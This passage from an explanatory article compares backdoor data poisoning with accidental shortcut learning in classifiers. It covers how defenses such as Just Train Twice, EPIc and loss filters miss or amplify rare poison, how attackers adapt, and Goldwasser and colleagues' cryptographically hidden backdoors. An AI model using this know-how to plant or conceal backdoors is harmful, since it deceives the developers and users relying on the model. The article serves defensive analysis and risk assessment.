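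The comparison with 0.5% exaggerates the gain somewhat. When the researchers kept the poison out of the upweighted set, the other examples in that set were still upweighted, so the poison's share of the training data fell to about 0.12%. An ordinary network trained on 1% poison might have learned more of the backdoor than that. But the researchers did find real amplification when they compared Just Train Twice with ordinary training on another CelebA attack, which mislabels members of one group without using a trigger. At a poisoning rate of 2%, this attack reduced accuracy on the targeted group by 0.3% under ordinary training and by 46.8% under Just Train Twice.

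The poison's share doesn't fully determine the result. On CelebA, where $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ was 50, the same calculation gives a share of about 7.5%, yet the attack almost always succeeded. That dataset had about 1,600 poisoned images instead of 48, and weight decay was a tenth as strong. On Waterbirds, reducing $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ from 100 to 20 lowered the poison's share to about 7.7%, but attack success rose to 66.6%. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it.

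### A defense that deletes minority examples

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents EPIc, a defense designed mainly against clean-label attacks on particular test images. EPIc uses each training example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the network's parameters. The altered images that make such an attack work tend to have gradients unlike those of other images in their class.

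After some initial training, EPIc picks the most central examples of each class, usually 10–30% of the data. It matches every example to the nearest of these central ones and deletes any central example with no others matched to it. It repeats this every few rounds of training. On CIFAR-10, EPIc cut the success rate of a leading attack from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%.

Rare but genuine examples can be isolated in the same way. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that EPIc generally removed the smallest minority group about as fast as it removed the poison. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with standard EPIc and 54.8% with a version that was prevented from deleting minority examples. With both versions, average accuracy was about 94% and the backdoor succeeded at most 0.3% of the time.

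The damage was smaller elsewhere. Worst-group accuracy fell from 59.0% to 55.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.9% to 43.6% on the full CelebA, both within the variation between runs. The reduced CelebA had only about 140 blond men, which may have left more of them isolated. *RPP* (2026) describes a related problem with whole classes. When some classes have far fewer examples than others, backdoor attacks work better and existing defenses work less well.

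Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then tried to combine EPIc with Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. They first ran EPIc to mark suspicious images, then removed those images from the error set so that Just Train Twice would not give them extra weight. If EPIc had marked only the poison, worst-group accuracy would have been above 80% and attack success below 1%. In practice, EPIc left too much poison in the error set if they stopped it early, and also removed the waterbirds on land if they stopped it late. Getting attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 percentage points.

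### What the theorem proves

The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, poisoned examples have a higher loss than examples from any genuine group. The proof covers a task with two classes and one spurious feature that has two values. The attacker flips the labels of examples from one group, without adding a trigger.

Let $p_g$ be the average probability that the first network gives to the correct label in group $g$. If the attacker flips the labels, the average probability of the new labels is $1 - p_g$. Suppose the attacker uses the group that the network finds easiest, with average $p_{\max}$. The paper assumes that $p_{\max} > 1 - p_g$ for every group, which is plausible if there is little poison. Rearranging gives

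$$1 - p_{\max} < p_g$$

On average, the network therefore considers the poisoned labels less likely than the labels of any genuine group.

The theorem extends this from averages to individual examples. Let $\mu_c$ be the average probability for a genuine group and $\mu_p$ the average for the poison. Assume that the two probabilities vary independently and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. If

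$$\sigma \leq \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}} - 1}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mu_c - \mu_p}{2}$$

then a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random genuine one with a probability of more than $1 - \epsilon$. This is a demanding condition. For a probability of 90%, $\sigma$ can be at most 12% of the gap between the averages. If the network gave minority labels an average probability of 40% and poisoned labels 5%, the standard deviation could be no more than about four percentage points.

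The theorem shows only that a method that selects the examples with the highest loss will pick the poison before the minority examples. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but its proof uses a loss cutoff halfway between $\mu_p$ and $\mu_c$ that separates most of the poison from most of the minority examples. A method that ignored examples above this cutoff could avoid most of the poison, if the developer knew where to set it.

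The theorem also doesn't apply to clean-label poisoning, to poison with a trigger that the network has begun to learn, or to methods that select examples by something other than loss, such as GEORGE's clusters, known groups or similarity to trusted data. But recording the groups would not necessarily help, because sorting the training images by label and background would put the 48 poisoned birds in the same group as the 56 real waterbirds on land.

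### Is poison easy or hard to learn?

These results seem to contradict the assumption, behind defenses that isolate an easy rule, that a trigger is easy to learn. That assumption comes from Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and each time the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

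Whether poison is easy or hard depends on how much of it there is and how strong the trigger is. The one-weight example shows why. If training starts at $w = 0$, takes very small steps and has no penalty, the trigger's effect after training time $t$ is

$$ws = r\left(1 - e^{-2ps^2t}\right)$$

The time to learn half of the rule is proportional to $1/(ps^2)$. Reducing the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% makes learning take about 17 times as long, while doubling the size of the trigger cuts the time to a quarter. But $ws$ approaches $r$ in every case, so a network can learn a rare trigger completely, even if it does so slowly.

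In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on CIFAR-10 when they tested the filter from Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates low-loss images. One of the attacks also adds cover images, which contain the trigger but have correct labels.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poison found by the filter | Attack success, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
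| Small patch | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Small patch | 0.3% | 2% | 99% |
| Faint pattern with cover images | 5% | 0% | 82% |
| Faint pattern with cover images | 0.3% | 0% | 51% |
| Clean-label, fine pattern | 5% | 93% | 99% |
| Clean-label, fine pattern | 0.3% | 1% | 70% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the filter found about three of the 150 images with the patch, although the attack worked almost as well as before. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, reports an even sharper change for a different clean-label attack. None of the 500 images the filter isolated were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were when it was 10%.

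The comparison also found that networks generally learn stronger triggers faster, though the small patches used in *BadNets* are an exception. In some tests, the network learned these patches more slowly than clean images, perhaps because random changes to the images during training disrupted them. Li, Koren and colleagues had turned off such changes, which may be one reason poisoned images looked so easy to learn in their experiments. The decoy method has a similar weakness. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that the side branch captures the trigger faster as the poisoning rate rises, but that at a 1% rate some weak triggers are harder to tell apart from easily learned ordinary features.

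Both kinds of method can therefore fail when the trigger is rare or weak: a low-loss filter misses the poison, and Just Train Twice may amplify it. If the trigger is common and strong, the first network in Just Train Twice should already classify the poisoned examples as the attacker wants, so they stay out of the error set. High loss doesn't reliably indicate poison either. In the attack that EPIc was designed to stop, the altered images that made the attack work did not have the highest loss.

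### Comparing with a trusted, balanced sample

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that minority examples can be separated from mislabeled ones because their loss is consistently high over time, whereas the loss of mislabeled examples is erratic. That may be true of random mistakes, which the paper tested. But poisoned examples all have the same trigger and wrong label, so their loss could be as consistent as a minority group's.

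A trusted sample offers more information. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, build a reference set that favors minority groups, using a validation set with correct labels and known groups. They compare training images only with reference images of the same class. For each training image $i$, they calculate a score $f_i$, which is high if giving the image more weight would make the training set less like the reference set. The image's weight is then

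$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor images with low scores. A real waterbird on land gets a high weight. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" gets a low one, because it doesn't look like the waterbirds in the reference set.

With 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds flipped at random, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.3%. Group DRO reached only 52.2%, even though it had group labels for the whole training set. When 60% of the minority-group images were mislabeled and all other labels were correct, this method still reached 78.3%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a sample with known groups to set the weights, and its method gave almost all mislabeled minority examples a weight close to zero.

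These experiments used label errors, not backdoors, but the mislabeled landbirds are the same kind of image as the 48 poisoned birds, except that the poisoned images have a white square. The method might therefore give the poisoned birds little weight too.

The trusted sample has to be balanced as well as clean. Guo, Pintor and colleagues propose a defense that needs only ten trusted images per class. It ignores training images whose labels disagree with the most similar class in the trusted sample, and makes the network unlearn images that are far from the trusted ones. In the tests in the table, it kept attack success below 2%, but it also flagged 2–3% of the clean images. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of their dataset, so errors at that rate could include all of them. If the ten trusted waterbirds were chosen at random from the training distribution, where 5% of waterbirds are on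 land, there would be a 60% chance that none of them was on land.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that a carefully balanced sample could solve this problem, but warn that it may be hard to collect enough minority examples and to be sure none are poisoned. Even a perfect sample may not stop a clean-label attack. If an attacker pasted the square onto images of real waterbirds on land without changing the labels, the images would still resemble the reference set and could receive high weights.

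## What does an attacker change?

A model can learn the same false rule from an attack or by accident. But an attacker chooses the feature behind the rule and sometimes the labels of examples that contain it, knows that the rule exists, and decides when to use it. These differences affect which checks work, and they matter even more after deployment, when someone who knows the feature can add it to many inputs.

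### Wrong labels

Most natural shortcuts come with correct labels, whereas an attacker can mislabel examples on purpose. Wrong labels make a backdoor easier to plant, but a label audit can find them.

Many attackers can't choose the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared database but antivirus software labels them. Clean-label attacks, which assume the attacker can't control the labels, are more realistic but typically need more poisoned examples, according to the guide.

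Training examples can be correctly labeled and still harm a spam filter. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack in which spammers fill their messages with words from legitimate email. The messages are correctly labeled as spam, but the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. The training data would be the same if the spammers had copied those words only to make their messages look legitimate.

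Accidents can also produce wrong labels that correlate with a feature. Suppose a hospital's software records every scan from its portable machine as "normal" by default. A classifier could then learn to associate the machine's marker with healthy patients. The data would look like dirty-label poisoning, even though nobody tampered with them.

### Patterns missing from the tests

Testing on data from another site can expose a natural shortcut, as it did when the pneumonia classifier performed poorly at a third hospital. The same test would miss a secret trigger, because X-rays from the new hospital wouldn't contain it.

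Testers could add their own patterns to the images, but they would have to guess the right one. An image of a handwritten digit is usually 28 × 28 pixels, so a 3 × 3 patch fits in 676 positions. If each pixel in the patch is black or white, there are 512 possible patches and about 346,000 possible triggers, few enough for a computer to try them all. With 256 shades of gray per pixel, the number rises to about $3 \times 10^{24}$, so testers need a guided search such as trigger inversion, which can miss the planted pattern.

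Rare natural features are hard to catch for the same reason. If one stop sign in 100,000 has a yellow square on it, a test set of 10,000 stop signs from another city has about a 10% chance of including one. The odd variable names that fool code models trained on clean data are also unlikely to appear in an ordinary test set. Testing on data from a second site is therefore most useful for catching common shortcuts, and only if the false link between the feature and the label is weaker there.

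Some planted triggers occur in normal use. Hu and colleagues showed that a trigger can be ordinary text, so a user may activate the backdoor without further action by the attacker.

### Adapting to the defense

An attacker who knows which defense a developer uses can design the poison to get past it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who propose a defense also try to break it. They cite a study that defeated 13 published defenses against altered test inputs by adapting its attacks to each one.

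Attackers can also wait until the developer has finished checking the original data. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to the malware-checking service VirusTotal until it misclassified the program. All three systems kept learning from new data, and the attackers created their poison after the first release, so even a perfect check of the original training set would have missed it.

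But attacks that are harder to detect also tend to succeed less often, and many real attackers don't seem to try very hard. The NIST guide cites a study of 4,600 cases that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 deliberate attempts to fool the detector, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image. Those attackers were trying to get past a finished model, so this is only indirect evidence about people who poison data.

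Accidental shortcuts don't adapt to a defense, but when developers fix only the ones they find, those that remain tend to be harder to find. Suppose a dataset has 100 shortcuts, and a check has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. The first check finds about 50. After the developer fixes those, about 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones remain, and another check of the same kind would find only about 9 of them. An attacker can aim for the hard kind from the start and test attacks against a copy of the defense.

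### One input in 100,000

Suppose the network in a fleet of cars has learned that a yellow square on a sign means a speed limit. It misclassifies 90% of stop signs with a square, and one stop sign in 100,000 has a square by chance. If the cars pass 10 million stop signs a year, about 100 will have a square, and the network will misclassify about 90 of those.

Now suppose someone who knows what the square does puts stickers on 20 stop signs, and 500 of these cars pass each sign every day. With the same network, the cars then make about 9,000 errors in one day, 100 times as many as chance would cause in a year.

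The expected number of errors in a year is

$$f\,(Nq + dm)$$

where $f$ is the error rate when the feature is present, $N$ is the number of inputs per year, and $q$ is the share of them that have the feature by chance. The probability that someone exploits the feature that year is $d$, and $m$ is the number of inputs they can then affect. In the example, $Nq$ is 100 and $m$ is 10,000 for a single day of stickers. Even a 1% chance of such an attack would double the expected number of errors, from 90 to 180.

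The formula is the same whether or not someone planted the rule. For a planted trigger, at least one person knows about the feature from the start. For a natural trigger, $d$ may be close to zero at first, but it can jump when a researcher publishes the feature or an attacker finds it with an automated search. A developer who estimated the risk from past accidents would then need a new estimate, even though the model and the roads hadn't changed.

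The attacker also needs some control over the inputs. Anyone can put a sticker on a sign, but if a satellite classifier's errors depend on the hour, an attacker could only choose when to move equipment.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, divides risk into exposure, severity and controllability (how well people can still prevent harm). An attacker can make all three worse by choosing many signs, fast roads, and blind bends where a driver would have no time to brake.

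### Backdoors without poisoned data

Some backdoors have nothing to do with the training data, so the comparison with shortcuts doesn't apply to them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly tells paying customers how to change a few digits in their applications to guarantee approval.

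One way to do this is with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a check that runs alongside the classifier and tests whether one part of each application is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. The check isn't hidden, though, so an expert who looked inside the model might notice it.

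A different method hides the backdoor even from someone with the model's complete description and the training data. It works for a small network that computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is a weighted sum of its values, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ returns +1 or −1. Training normally sets the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$ from the data. The company uses the correct data and training method but tampers with the random numbers so that, for a secret vector $k$, each $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

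Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can distinguish these numbers from properly random ones, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are too hard to solve. The proof covers only detectors with limited computing power, so Vassilev and colleagues overstate the result when they call such backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable".

No check of the dataset would help here, because the data contain no false link. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an attacker who relied on poisoned data probably couldn't hide a backdoor this well, since statistical defenses already find traces of poisoning. But their strongest result covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, and they leave open whether that backdoor would survive further training. They show that the signature check can survive, because any network can be rebuilt so that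 the standard training method no longer changes it.

The methods also differ in who can exploit them. Seeing many signed applications doesn't help anyone sign a new one, so only people with the key can use the signature backdoor. With the cosine network, anyone who compares one altered input with its original learns $k$ and can change the answer for other inputs. By contrast, anyone who looks for a model's ordinary weaknesses can potentially exploit them.

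To protect itself, the bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them correctly. It could also add random noise to each application several times and average the answers, which cancels the effect of changes much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for a larger change.

### Poisoning without a trigger

A person can also create a shortcut on purpose without planting a backdoor. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* describes one example, noise that makes images useless for training. People may add this noise to protect their photos, for example from companies that would use them to build face recognition systems.

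The researchers tested whether an easy false rule is enough for such an attack by creating noise without looking at the images. They chose a random center for each class and scattered points around it, then turned each point into a pattern of 8 × 8 pixel blocks. They made the patterns too faint to notice and added them to images of the matching class. A standard network trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images scored 13.5% on clean test images, compared with 94.7% when trained without the noise. When only one class had the noise, accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class and stayed at 94.7% on the others.

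*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* supports the comparison between poisoning and shortcuts, but the attack it describes is almost the opposite of a backdoor. A backdoored model fails when the trigger is present, whereas a model trained on this attack's noise fails when the noise is absent, as it is in nearly all ordinary inputs. The attacker therefore doesn't have to activate the failure, but can't keep it hidden until a convenient moment either.

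This also makes the attack easier to notice. Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance measures usually reveal such attacks. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that simple networks can detect these poisoned datasets, and proves that, for certain types of noise, even a linear classifier can separate the classes.

### One hazard with two causes

Hazard analysis lists the ways a system can cause harm, with the causes and controls for each. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argue that taking attackers into account doesn't change the hazards but may change the estimated likelihood of an accident. They also warn that an attacker can weaken safety barriers, or defeat several that engineers had assumed were independent.

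Official guidance tends to cover one kind of cause at a time. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which ISO now lists for revision, addresses inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and leaves hazard analysis to other standards. The NIST guide covers attacks and excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker. A team that used only one of these documents could miss one kind of cause of the stop-sign errors.

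Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher studied an experimental self-driving vehicle in *Impact of security on safety*. One entry in their hazard log lists both an ordinary hardware fault and a security problem as possible causes of unnecessary emergency stops. Because of that entry, they recommended checks that the camera feed is live and clear. They assumed a highly skilled attacker, because once a vehicle is on sale, anyone can buy one and practice on it.

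A similar entry for the yellow square might look like this. The figures are invented, and the entry includes a map of known stop signs as an additional control.

| Hazard: car drives past a stop sign | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | In the training photos, yellow squares happened to appear almost only on speed-limit signs | Someone added photos of stop signs with yellow squares, labeled as speed limits (backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023) |
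| Likelihood | About 90 errors a year, from the share of stop signs with a square | Depends on who knows about the square and how many signs they can reach; 20 signs give 9,000 errors a day |
| Credit for label review | None, because the labels are right | Some, if reviewers check enough labels |
| Credit for a map that lists 95% of stop signs | Prevents about 95% of errors | None at signs missing from the map, which an attacker can choose |
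| Credit for 3 million stop signs passed without an error after retraining | Good evidence that errors are now rare | Almost none, because the attacker may be waiting |
| Action | Add correctly labeled photos of stop signs with squares, then retrain | The same, and also trace the source of the photos and investigate repeated errors at one sign |

The map would reduce accidental errors from 90 a year to four or five. It might not prevent any of the errors caused by an attacker who knows which stop signs are missing from it, but it would limit the attack to those signs, which are 5% of the total.

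The difference is even greater for the road test. If errors occur independently, 3 million passes without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about one in a million. This calculation also assumes that future roads resemble those in the test, and an attacker can use stickers to make them differ.

The entry also needs protection, because anyone who reads it learns which sticker to use. Bloomfield and colleagues' *Security-Informed Safety* recommends that engineers consider whether leaked information about a system could help an attacker. A developer would therefore have good reason to restrict access to the entry at least until every car had the retrained network.
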